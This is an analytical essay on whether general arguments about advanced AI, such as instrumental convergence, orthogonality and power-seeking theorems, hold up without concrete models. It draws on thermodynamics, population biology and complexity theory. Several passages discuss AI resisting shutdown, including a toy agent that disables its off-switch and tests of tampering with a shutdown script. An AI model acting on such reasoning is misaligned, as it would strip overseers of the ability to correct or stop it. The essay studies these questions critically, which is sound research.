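# Judging General Arguments about AI Minds without a Concrete Model

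## What a general argument claims, and what a concrete model adds

Many arguments about advanced AI concern systems that nobody has built yet. A general argument makes a claim about all, most or some members of a class of AI systems without specifying their design. A concrete model is a description specific enough to check step by step, such as a set of equations, an account of how training would produce some behaviour, or a program that runs. Since at least the late 2000s, people have disagreed about how much confidence a general argument deserves before anyone supplies a concrete model, and about who should supply one.

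In a typical dispute over a general argument about AI, one person says that advanced AIs would resist shutdown whatever their design, because a system without power cannot finish its task. Another asks which AI they mean and points out that chess programs don't resist being closed. The first replies that the argument isn't about any particular program, and the second says that this is what is wrong with it. The dispute can continue indefinitely, partly because "advanced AIs would resist shutdown" combines several claims, and evidence that settles one may have no bearing on the others.

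The AIs in question are usually examples of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning an AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk from the website Nintil, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who calls general intelligence a meaningless concept. He argues that a strategy is intelligent only relative to a goal and an environment. For example, a clever play in basketball is a stupid one for somebody trying to lose. The essay replies that Pinker has himself supplied a workable definition. Systems can be better or worse at reaching whatever goals they are given, and some system could beat humans at a great many goals in a single environment, Earth in this century. That seems enough to give the term a meaning, though it leaves open how many tasks count as "most", and which ones.

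The shutdown argument rests on two claims about such systems. One is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and points out that a search for good plans can serve any goal. For example, a machine could apply enormous skill to counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

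Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version in *The basic AI drives* (2008), and Bostrom gave a more guarded one. Bostrom argues that if an agent's goal extends some way into the future, the agent can often make success more likely by still being there to act. It therefore has a reason to go on existing, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

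### Four claims that sound alike

"Advanced AIs would resist shutdown" has at least four readings, and they need quite different support.

| Reading | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some advanced AI could resist shutdown | One example, or a coherent description of one | A proof that no such system is possible |
| Every advanced AI would resist shutdown | A proof that covers the whole class | One counterexample |
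| Most advanced AIs would resist shutdown | A measure (a rule giving weights to the members of the class) under which the resisters are a majority | Showing that they are a minority under that measure |
| Any AI that can do task T would resist shutdown | A derivation of the behaviour from the ability | One system that does T and does not resist |

The claim that every advanced AI would seek survival, resources and greater intelligence is easy to refute with a counterexample. *Basic AI drives*, on the LessWrong Wiki, lists several. If two AIs share a goal, the weaker one may conclude that it should destroy itself and leave the goal to the stronger one. An AI's goal might also be to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. Any one of these is enough to refute the claim about every advanced AI. Whether they refute the same claim about most advanced AIs depends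 on how much weight such goals get, and a different weighting can turn a majority into a minority.

The claim about task T deserves more attention than it usually gets. Suppose T is running a company for a year. An AI that can do this must be able to get around obstacles that nobody foresaw. That follows almost directly from the job description, so no blueprint of the AI is needed. Whether such an AI would treat its own shutdown as another obstacle is a further, contestable step. The claim's weakness is that it doesn't apply to systems that can't do the job, so its relevance to real systems depends largely on whether they can do T in the full sense that the derivation needs.

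The orthogonality thesis claims that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal could exist, so one example, such as a highly intelligent system that only wants to count sand, would not prove it. Bostrom supports the thesis with a general recipe that keeps the planner and swaps the goal. He writes "more or less any" and concedes some exceptions, so one impossible pairing would not refute it. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A refutation would have to rule out a large region of pairings, for instance by showing that great intelligence brings moral goodness with it. Bostrom replies that even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, a system might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. This is a fair defence,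 but it depends on a narrow definition of "intelligence".

The orthogonality thesis does not establish how likely any pairing of intelligence and goals is. In a footnote, Bostrom describes the pairings as logically possible and denies that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than any human) some chosen goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a blog commentary on his later book, notes that Bostrom likewise supposes only that someone *could* program a superintelligent AI with stable, overwhelming final goals. To conclude from orthogonality that the AIs companies build will have alien goals, one also needs an argument that such goals are likely.

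Instrumental convergence is harder to classify because its two main proponents word it differently. Omohundro expects the drives in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design", which sounds like a claim about every system. But he defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which protects the claim from counterexamples such as the self-destroying AI. A defender could attribute any system's docility to counteraction, so the claim is testable only once the defender has said in advance what counts as counteracting a drive. Bostrom introduces the thesis with "almost any intelligent agent", but his formal statement says only "many intelligent agents", with a wide range of goals and situations. A million designs are many, but they could still be a small fraction of all possible designs. So the person who said "whatever their design" claimed more than Bostrom's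 formal statement does, and it is reasonable to ask them "Which AI?"

### An engine that nobody has to inspect

Some general arguments do let us reject a design without examining it, and the standard example comes from thermodynamics. A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest into something cold. In the 1820s, the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out that there is a limit to the share it can turn into work. That limit is 1 − Tc/Th, where Th and Tc are the absolute temperatures of the hot and cold sides, in kelvins. For an engine running between 500 K and 300 K, it is 40%. The limit applies to "any heat engine operating between these two temperatures", according to OpenStax's textbook chapter *Carnot's Perfect Heat Engine*. An engineer can therefore reject a design that is claimed to reach 45% between 500 K and 300 K without looking at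 the drawings.

The drawings do not matter because the proof never refers to how the engine is built. The physics notes *Carnot to entropy* start from an arbitrary engine, named Ivor, and compare it with an ideal reversible one. With the inventor's numbers, Ivor takes 100 joules from the hot side, does 45 joules of work and dumps 55 joules on the cold side. Of those 45 joules, 40 can be used to run the ideal engine backwards, as a refrigerator. At 40% efficiency in reverse, it takes 60 joules from the cold side and delivers 100 to the hot side. The hot side is then back where it started, the cold side has lost 5 joules, and 5 joules of work are left over. Together, the two engines have turned heat from a single body entirely into work with no other effect, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

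There are three reasons for this confidence. Physicists have tested the second law for more than a century and a half without finding a failure. Heat, work and temperature are measured with instruments, so two observers will not disagree for long about whether the hot side is at 500 K. It is also clear which devices count as heat engines. A hydrogen fuel cell is not one, because it turns chemical energy directly into electricity, so an inventor who claims 45% efficiency for a fuel cell may well be right.

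Patent offices routinely reason this way about perpetual motion machines, which would put out more energy than they take in or get round the second law in Ivor's way. The UK Intellectual Property Office treats them as a class in *Section 4* of its patent manual, under which a device whose alleged operation clearly contradicts well-established physical laws has no industrial application and so gets no patent. In one refusal, the office observed that inventors had built many such machines and that none had proved workable. US examiners do not ordinarily ask for a working model of an invention, but the US patent manual, as quoted by the patent firm BlueIron (2024), makes an exception for perpetual motion. *Newman v. Quigg* (1988), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, quotes the similar reasoning that once the examiner has pointed out that an invention contradicts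 known scientific principles, the burden shifts to the applicant.

In "Which AI?", by contrast, the critic asks the person making the general argument for a concrete model. Some defenders of general arguments about AI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, have drawn a parallel with perpetual motion. The parallel is limited because the AI arguments currently share rather little with thermodynamics. There is no tested law about which goals a mind of a given ability will have, and no instrument measures goals the way a thermometer measures temperature. In 2019 remarks reproduced in *Set Sail For Fail?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel complained that the case for AI catastrophe often relies on "fuzzy, abstract concepts" such as optimization power, and on toy scenarios that are hard to map onto anything recognisably plausible. These problems don't make the arguments wrong, but they do make them less certain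 than the second law.

### Does it follow, and does it apply?

Someone who wants to defend the claim that the engine is 45% efficient can dispute the derivation of Carnot's limit, or argue that the machine is not a heat engine working between 500 K and 300 K. General arguments about AI can be challenged in the same two ways, by disputing that the conclusion follows from the premises or that real systems satisfy the premises.

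Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies only to agents that meet its premises. These are roughly that the agent has a goal that extends into the future, that it could do something to advance that goal later, that it understands what shutdown would prevent, and that it has no stronger reason to allow shutdown. A chess program fails the third premise because its search covers only board positions, not whether it is switched off. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every AI would try to preserve itself, but not to Bostrom's argument.

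The step from "the goal needs someone to pursue it" to "this system will resist shutdown" needs an extra premise, that no substitute is available. Bostrom himself notes that software agents can make exact duplicates of themselves, so that keeping one particular copy alive "need not be an important instrumental value". An agent that meets the first three premises but has twenty copies working on the same goal elsewhere has little reason to protect any one of them.

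A critic who asks "Which AI?" may be objecting to the argument's derivation or to its application to real systems. To answer the first objection, the defender has to state the missing premise. To answer the second, the defender needs evidence about the AIs that people are building or are likely to build, which a tighter derivation would not provide.

### Grades of concrete model

Concrete models come in grades, and each grade lets a critic make objections that were not available before.

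The most modest kind of concrete model is a toy formal one. Suppose an agent earns one point for each day it runs, up to ten days, and its operators plan to switch it off after the third. It can disable the switch by giving up c points. It ends with 3 points if it leaves the switch alone and 10 − c if it disables it, so an agent that maximises points will disable the switch whenever c is below 7. If the operators will use the switch only with probability p, the threshold falls to 7p. A critic can then change the assumptions and see that the motive disappears if the operators award 7 points for accepting shutdown, or if the agent can earn no points after the second day. The model cannot show whether any real system adds up points like this.

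An architecture sketch lists the parts of a system and how they connect, such as a language model that proposes plans, a second model that scores them, and a memory that carries goals from one session to the next. An engineer can object that operators wipe the memory between tasks, so nothing would carry a goal past the shutdown. A training story explains how the behaviour would arise. For example, developers might reward only finished tasks, so training strengthens habits that avoid interruption. A critic can reply that interruptions were too rare in training to have any effect, or that a simpler habit would have earned the same reward.

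A dated scenario lists events in order with dates, so anyone can compare it with the news. But each added event is one more thing that can fail to happen, which makes the whole scenario less probable, and a critic who refutes one event may not have refuted the general claim. With a running system, researchers can measure behaviour. For example, they can give the system access to its own shutdown script and count how often it tampers with the script. Any tampering shows that the behaviour is possible. But the count covers only one system in one test, and extending the result to a whole class of systems takes another general argument.

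Even a moderately detailed model can change what a dispute is about. *Set Sail For Fail?* assumes an AGI that descends from language models and runs on hardware similar to today's. It rules out advanced nanotechnology and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the process that makes AI better, so that each gain speeds up the next. Under these assumptions, the old worry that an AGI would copy itself all over the internet becomes a question about memory. GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters, needs about 350 gigabytes of memory just to load. Personal computers have far less, so according to the essay, only large data centres could host useful copies.

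The essay's reviewers responded with similarly concrete points. Carl Shulman thought distributed computing was more feasible than the essay allowed. Niccolò Zanichelli pointed to a simulation in which training large models across the internet was only 1.3 to 3.5 times slower. Matthew McAteer raised the possibility of compressing the model, and the essay concedes that this might weaken its conclusion. The disagreement wasn't resolved, but it was clear what would resolve it, and nobody had to argue about the meaning of "intelligence". However, the essay assumes its AGI has a hostile goal, so it doesn't address whether AIs with arbitrary goals would be dangerous, which is the question the general arguments were about.

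### What detail costs

Population biologists faced the same problem with their own models in the 1960s. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the ecologist Richard Levins (1966) wrote that a fully faithful model of several interacting species would require perhaps a hundred simultaneous partial differential equations, with hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Even if someone solved the equations, the answer would mean nothing to a human reader. Biologists therefore simplify, and Levins held that they cannot maximise generality, realism and precision together. Many fishery biologists gave up generality to get testable numbers for one particular situation. Physicists who had moved into biology gave up realism, using simple predator-prey equations that left out time lags. Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision,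 assuming only that a curve rises or bends a certain way and predicting only that one quantity would exceed another.

"Agents will tend to gather resources" is the kind of claim Levins made, since it gives a direction but no amount. Levins saw that such a result may come from a model's simplifying assumptions rather than the biology, and proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological core but simplify differently. Levins called a result on which the models agree a robust theorem, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." For example, three quite different models all gave the result that species in uncertain environments evolve broad niches.

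Other results failed when the assumptions changed slightly. From the standard growth equation, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the population, K the level the environment can support and r the intrinsic rate of increase, one can derive that a high r leads to a smaller average population. Subtracting a term px for outside predation can reverse this result. With K fixed, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which increases with r. The result about the agent with the ten-day job is fragile in the same way, because the agent loses its motive for disabling the switch once the operators reward a quiet shutdown enough.

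Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that the supposed trade-off is not a real constraint. They call a model more general if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it takes account of more of the variables known to matter. By these definitions, dN/dt = rN + αN² is both more general and more realistic than dN/dt = rN, because it includes an extra factor and covers every case the simpler equation covers (when α is zero) as well as others. They also doubted the argument from robustness, because agreement among models that are all false does not make their shared conclusion true.

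Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that the original claim was about maximising all three qualities, and that one can sometimes raise them together. A poor model can improve on all three, and the conflict begins near the limit of what is achievable. On robustness, Levins replied that the models share a core that may well be true, and that their agreement is stronger evidence when their other assumptions cover more of the plausible alternatives. Levins also gave an example of detail that makes a model *less* realistic. Plants do need nutrients, but a model that names only zinc and magnesium implies that nitrogen does not matter. A later paper, *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, examines a related trade-off through three case studies and concludes that the best way to handle it depends heavily on context rather than on strict theoretical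 limits.

Orzack and Sober seem to be right that no law of logic forces the trade-off at every step, and Levins's reply more or less grants this. The weaker trade-off that remains still matters to the debate over AI, and it counts against both sides. A critic who insists on detail may get a model like the zinc-and-magnesium one, with a single route to disaster, and conclude that blocking that route removes the danger. A defender cannot excuse the absence of any model by saying that detail reduces generality. That excuse works only near the point where adding detail must reduce generality, and an argument that exists only in words is often far from that point. Writing down the ten-day agent took a few lines, and it revealed two conditions that the phrase "whatever their design" had hidden.

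## Proofs that cover every capable agent or every learning method

The agent with the ten-day job was one small model, and a result about it covers only agents built the same way. Mathematicians can also prove results about a whole class of systems, as Carnot did for heat engines. Two recent theorems about AI are meant to be this general. The first concerns what any sufficiently capable agent must have learned about its surroundings. The second would, if it applied, rule out building human-level AI by training a system on examples of human behaviour.

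Both theorems apply to any AI that fits their definitions, whatever its architecture. Readers can still ask whether the conclusions follow from the definitions, and whether the systems people care about fit those definitions.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that reliably achieves many long and varied goals must contain information about how its environment works. Anyone who can question such an agent about its choices can work out, approximately, the probabilities that govern its environment. This result limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model, and that a machine can therefore behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without building an inner picture of how things work.

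The theorem's environment has a finite number of states and actions. Taking an action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a probability that never changes. For example, when a delivery robot at the foot of a wet ramp drives forward, it might reach the top 30% of the time and slide back the other 70%. The theorem also assumes that the robot always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of the probabilities for each action in each state, with a limit on the error.

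The simplest goals are to reach some state or take some action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are chains of these, and a chain's depth is the number of goals in it. For example, "clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger" has a depth of 3. An either-or goal can be met by completing any one of several chains, and its depth is that of the longest one.

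The failure rate, written δ, measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The theorem covers any agent that stays within its failure rate on every goal up to some depth n.

To discover what the robot's choices imply about the ramp, an experimenter gives it an either-or goal. The robot must turn left or right at the start and then try the ramp 100 times. If it turns left, it must reach the top *at most* 30 times, and if it turns right, *more than* 30 times. Either way, it has to keep coming back to the ramp and driving forward, so the only real decision is the first turn. The better choice depends on how slippery the ramp is.

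The experimenter then asks again with other thresholds. If the threshold is 0, the robot should turn right, since it will almost certainly reach the top at least once. If the threshold is 100, it should turn left, because that choice cannot fail. The best possible agent switches where the two options are closest to even. For a ramp with a true success probability of 0.30, the chances near that point are as follows.

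| Threshold | Chance of at most that many successes | Chance of more | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 29 | 0.46 | 0.54 | Right |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Left |
| 31 | 0.63 | 0.37 | Left |

The switch comes at 30 out of 100, so the experimenter estimates the probability at 0.30. The experimenter needs only the robot's first move in answer to each question, and doesn't have to open up the robot or watch it climb the ramp.

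A less competent agent gives a less precise estimate. With a failure rate of 0.2, the robot may pick the worse option if its chance of success is at least 80% of the better one's. That permits a mistake at 29 or 30, but not at 28 or 31. The robot must therefore switch at 29, 30 or 31, and the estimate is off by at most 0.01.

The theorem's general bound is looser, because it has to hold for every probability and every failure rate below 1. If p is the true probability, the error is at most

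√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A test with 100 trials has depth 201, because each trial adds two parts (get to the ramp and drive forward, then land in the right place) and the first turn adds one more. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 0.05. Greater depth can make up for poor performance, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 has the same guaranteed accuracy if it maintains that rate up to depth 1,601.

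The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the ramp collapses once in a thousand attempts, the error bound at depth 201 and δ = 0.2 is about 0.0035, more than three times the probability of a collapse. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard while treating a collapse as impossible.

Richens and colleagues separately prove an exception to the theorem for agents that pursue only goals they must reach at the very next step. Such agents need not have a world model. For example, if all actions in an environment have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities of those effects, so an observer learns nothing about the probabilities from the agent's choices. The theorem is therefore a claim about any AI that can achieve goals with several steps.

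Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the questioning in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each amount, and questioned them using goals of depth 10 to 600. The average error in the estimates was 0.171 for the least trained agents at depth 10. For the most trained agents, it was 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.031 at depth 600. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the method still recovered fairly accurate estimates.

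However, these agents had learned an explicit model of the environment and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that questioning can recover a model that is already there. The proof, not the experiment, supports the claim that an agent trained without an explicit model will acquire one.

### What "contain" means, and which agents qualify

Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have proved only that a capable agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one for planning. An enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and every possible history would meet the definition of a capable agent. An experimenter could extract the ramp's probability from the table's entries, although nothing in it plans or imagines anything.

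The word "model" has caused confusion here before. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", which is famous for supposedly showing that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that it actually shows, under strong assumptions, that a good controller responds to each state in a fixed way. By that standard, a controller that does the same thing in every state would count as a "model". The newer theorem improves on this because the information it recovers is enough to simulate the environment. But according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers still apply "world model" to everything from video generators to learned simulators, and even a policy can be regarded as implicitly containing one.

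Whether real agents fit the assumptions is harder to settle. Nobody can list the states of a hospital or a company, its rules change, and most of what matters is hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the restrictions by covering agents that choose at random and agents that see only part of their surroundings.

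If the agent can choose at random, the failure rate must be below one half. This is because an agent that tosses a fair coin before its first turn will always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet an experimenter will learn nothing from its choices.

More strangely, the result also holds when states are hidden, even for a robot that sees nothing. The goals have no deadline, so a blind robot can wander at random and will eventually try the ramp as often as required. It only has to get the first turn right, and for that it needs the probability. It may achieve its goal without ever finding out, because the goal refers to where the robot is, not to what it observes. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals concern only observations, and that it might also fail if agents lost points for being slow.

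That seems an important limitation, since people usually give AI agents deadlines and judge them on visible results. But the agent doesn't need to be good at everything. Richens and colleagues require competence on only a small set of the goals they define, and Cifuentes shows that goals offering a choice between just two chains are enough for agents that do not randomise. To apply the theorem to an actual assistant or robot, somebody would still have to show that it performs well on goals of this kind. Even then, the theorem would not show what the agent is trying to achieve, which is the subject of the theorems on power-seeking.

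### A theorem against learning human-level AI

Richens and colleagues also conclude that if general agents must learn how the world works, then training one is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world it will act in. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, hold that the required models of open-ended environments are unachievable, and they dismiss rising benchmark scores as unreliable. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more precise impossibility claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*.

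The proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a human might do in it, both coded as strings of 0s and 1s. Ingenia can draw as many examples as time allows from a probability distribution, D. Ingenia must find a program, within a fixed size limit, that behaves in a human-like way in new situations.

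The standard for "human-like" is very low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s the ones that a human might display in situation s. A program that guesses at random picks a suitable behaviour with probability |B_s|/|B|. Ingenia's program A only has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the length of the description of a situation and ε(n) is a small margin. The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, though no faster than one over some fixed power of n. For example, if 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are suitable, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and a program that succeeds slightly more often could qualify. Ingenia doesn't even have to find such a program every time, as long as the chance of finding one doesn't shrink too fast either.

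Van Rooij and colleagues also grant Ingenia error-free data, a guarantee that a suitable program exists, and the use of any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will invent. They then prove that the problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. The proof assumes that some widely believed but unproved conjectures in complexity theory are true. To compare a fixed power with exponential growth, when n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

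The proof is a reduction, meaning that it turns a problem already known to be hard into the one at issue. The hard problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, also starts with a supply of examples, each consisting of a string x and a single bit y. Either some short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to determine which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

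Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone facing Perfect-vs-Chance could feed it their examples, calling each x a "situation" and each y a "behaviour", then test the resulting program on fresh examples and repeat this several times. If any of the programs beat chance, a perfect predictor must exist. If none did, they could conclude with high confidence that there isn't one. This would be a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which no fast method can solve, so Ingenia cannot have a fast learning method.

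Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that claims that AGI will inevitably arrive are false, and that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They write that current systems can seem human-like because people test them too gently, and that rigorous tests expose the difference. They also argue that building a mind one ability at a time would not avoid the theorem, because if the parts could be learned and combined tractably, then so could the whole, which the theorem rules out.

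### Human behaviour or any behaviour?

The weak point is the distribution D. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, observes that D has two meanings. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce it as a description of what humans do in various situations, but in their proof it can be any distribution that a reasonably fast process can generate. The reduction depends on the broader meaning because it gives Ingenia's method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with humans. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail on those examples, in which case there is no contradiction.

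Requiring Ingenia's method to work for every such distribution would fix the proof. The theorem would then be true but much less interesting, because it would show that no method can learn everything a fast program can do, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s. For instance, a cryptographic hash function is quick to compute, but its outputs look random to anyone trying to learn the pattern. A conclusion about AGI would also require showing that human behaviour is similarly hard to learn.

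Guerzhoy supports the objection by applying the same proof to other tasks. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images, every step works as well as it did before. But neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The proof would also imply that a computer can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, a trivial task, so something must be wrong with it.

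The objection also undermines the defence that the real problem must be harder than Ingenia's because Ingenia's is so idealised. Van Rooij and colleagues made the problem easier by supplying perfect data and asking for very little, but they also made it harder by demanding success on distributions that no human would produce. Without a way to compare the two effects, we cannot conclude that the real problem is at least as hard as the idealised one.

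The same gap between "all" and "this one" appears in Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem concerns any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as ever printing the number 7. For any such property, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

The reason is another reduction, which turns any program into a new one that runs the original without showing its output and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 only if the original stops. A perfect checker for 7s could therefore be used to tell whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

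Rice's theorem rules out a single method for verifying the behaviour of all programs, but it doesn't prove that nobody could ever verify a particular AI's behaviour. Programmers verify particular programs all the time. We can tell without a general procedure that a program that prints 3 and stops will never print 7. Engineers also use checking tools that sometimes raise false alarms, and they write important software in a form that makes it easier to check. Somebody who builds an AI can likewise choose which program to build.

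Ingenia has less freedom, because human behaviour is already given. It might be easy or hard to learn, and the theorem doesn't show which. There are some reasons to expect it to be easier than the worst case. Human chess moves follow the rules of chess, and natural images have a layered structure that some network designs exploit. Guerzhoy adds that any real learning method has inductive biases, built-in tendencies to find some patterns sooner than others, and that a method with suitable biases can succeed where a blind search would fail. This doesn't prove that a suitable method for human behaviour exists, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does.

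Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij and colleagues, and van Rooij individually, have stressed in reply that the proof allows only distributions that a fast process can generate. If human thinking is a fast computation, human behaviour belongs to that class. But the class also includes the outputs of hash functions, and human behaviour isn't necessarily hard to learn just because some other members of the class are.

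A better reply would be that humans can follow any algorithm, at least with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes the hard cases too. Van Rooij and colleagues mention this ability for a different purpose. Guerzhoy doubts that it rescues the theorem. People have small working memories, so they write down their intermediate steps, and learning is easier if the examples include those steps. Without them, the problem may become impossible for an uninteresting reason, as when a learner has to predict encrypted messages without seeing the key. It also isn't clear that people carry out arbitrary algorithms, rather than a modest number of familiar ones. This reply seems to me the most promising way to repair the proof, but someone would have to show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour matters.

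*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) raises a further difficulty for the broader claim that creating human-level minds is intractable. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures with human-level language. If no physical process could do this tractably, then either our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident or the usual assumptions of complexity theory are wrong. This suggests that the theorem, even if someone repaired it, would block only one route to a human-level mind. It is not a counterexample to the theorem itself, since evolution didn't learn from recordings of human behaviour.

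As of December 2026, AI models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. These successes are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that practical systems fall short of even Ingenia's very low standard, though they do not refute a theorem about arbitrary distributions.

Van Rooij and Guest were still calling AI systems decoys in 2026, in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. Part of that position can be defended without the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that many different algorithms can sort a list with identical results, so a system could match human behaviour perfectly while working quite differently inside. That is a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of the human mind, but it is not a reason to think that nobody can build a system with human-level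 abilities.

Readers could check both proofs without a description of any AI, and the dispute moved to whether real systems fit the assumptions. Applying the world-model theorem to real systems requires details about the environment and the goals at which real agents succeed, and applying the intractability theorem requires details about the structure of human behaviour. Most of this detail is not about the AI's design. Formality still helped, as Guerzhoy acknowledges. Because van Rooij and colleagues had written out their definitions and proof, a critic could find the exact step that treated human behaviour as if it could be any behaviour at all.

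## Claims about most goals and most trained networks

Both of those theorems cover every member of a class. A claim about *most* AIs also needs a measure, which gives each member a weight. In a town, each resident can simply count once, but for goals or neural networks it isn't obvious what to count or why each item should count equally. Two arguments about AI have depended on this choice: a theorem about whether agents seek power, and an argument that training will tend to produce AIs that only pretend to share our aims.

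### Eighteen orderings out of twenty-four

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of instrumental convergence for idealised agents.

An agent has to choose between shutting down and staying on. If it shuts down, it stays off for good. If it stays on, it can settle permanently in a library, a workshop or a garden. Each of these four outcomes gives a fixed reward per day, and the agent tries to maximize its long-run average reward, so four numbers define its goal. An agent that gets 4 for being off, 3 for the library, 2 for the workshop and 1 for the garden will shut down.

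There are 24 ways to assign the numbers 1 to 4 to the four outcomes. Being off gets the 4 in six of them, and another outcome gets it in the other 18. So staying on is better under three quarters of these goals, although survival has no value in itself under any of them.

We can reach the same figure by swapping rewards. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping its reward for being off with its reward for the library gives a goal that favours staying on. Swapping with the workshop or the garden instead gives two more. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has three partners that favour staying on, and it shares none of them with any other goal that favours shutdown.

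Turner and colleagues extend this trick to environments with any finite number of states. They start with any reward function, which assigns a reward to each state, and list every reward function that can be made by shuffling those rewards among the states. They call this list an orbit. An action "tends" to be optimal if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour it as favour the alternative. They prove that, under some conditions, an action tends to be optimal if relabelling some states would turn the lasting outcomes available after the alternative into a subset of those available after the action.

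Being off is a single state that the agent can never leave, so a copy of it is easy to find elsewhere. In Pac-Man, for example, touching a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of ways to continue. Avoiding the ghosts is therefore optimal under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

The paper also defines power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is

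POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s, γ) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The discount rate γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The factor in front converts a total into an average per day. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that has stayed on can choose the best of three draws, which averages 3/4, so staying on is "power-seeking" in the paper's sense. The definition doesn't depend on there being other people, so an agent alone in an empty world can also seek power.

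### Changing the weights

The theorem holds for every orbit, whatever rewards we start with, but it still depends on a measure, because it counts every shuffled version within an orbit once. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this choice in a footnote, and note that some versions may be more likely than others in practice.

Suppose the agent's designers want it to accept shutdown and are fairly good at their job. Each of the six goals that favour shutdown might then be ten times as likely as each of the other 18. The six have a combined weight of 60, against 18 for the rest, so the agent shuts down with probability 60/78, or 77%. Any ratio above 3 makes shutdown more likely than not. The theorem is still true, because it concerns how many goals favour each action, but we can no longer use it to infer what this agent will probably do.

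The result can also reverse for goals that nobody designed with shutdown in mind. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post explaining the theory, the paper's lead author, Alexander Turner, mentions a contrived case in which only candy is ever rewarded, so eating the candy is the more likely choice even if it rules out everything else. In a less contrived example, every state's reward is drawn from the same skewed distribution. In one small environment, at one discount rate, about 91% of the resulting goals favour the path that leaves *fewer* choices.

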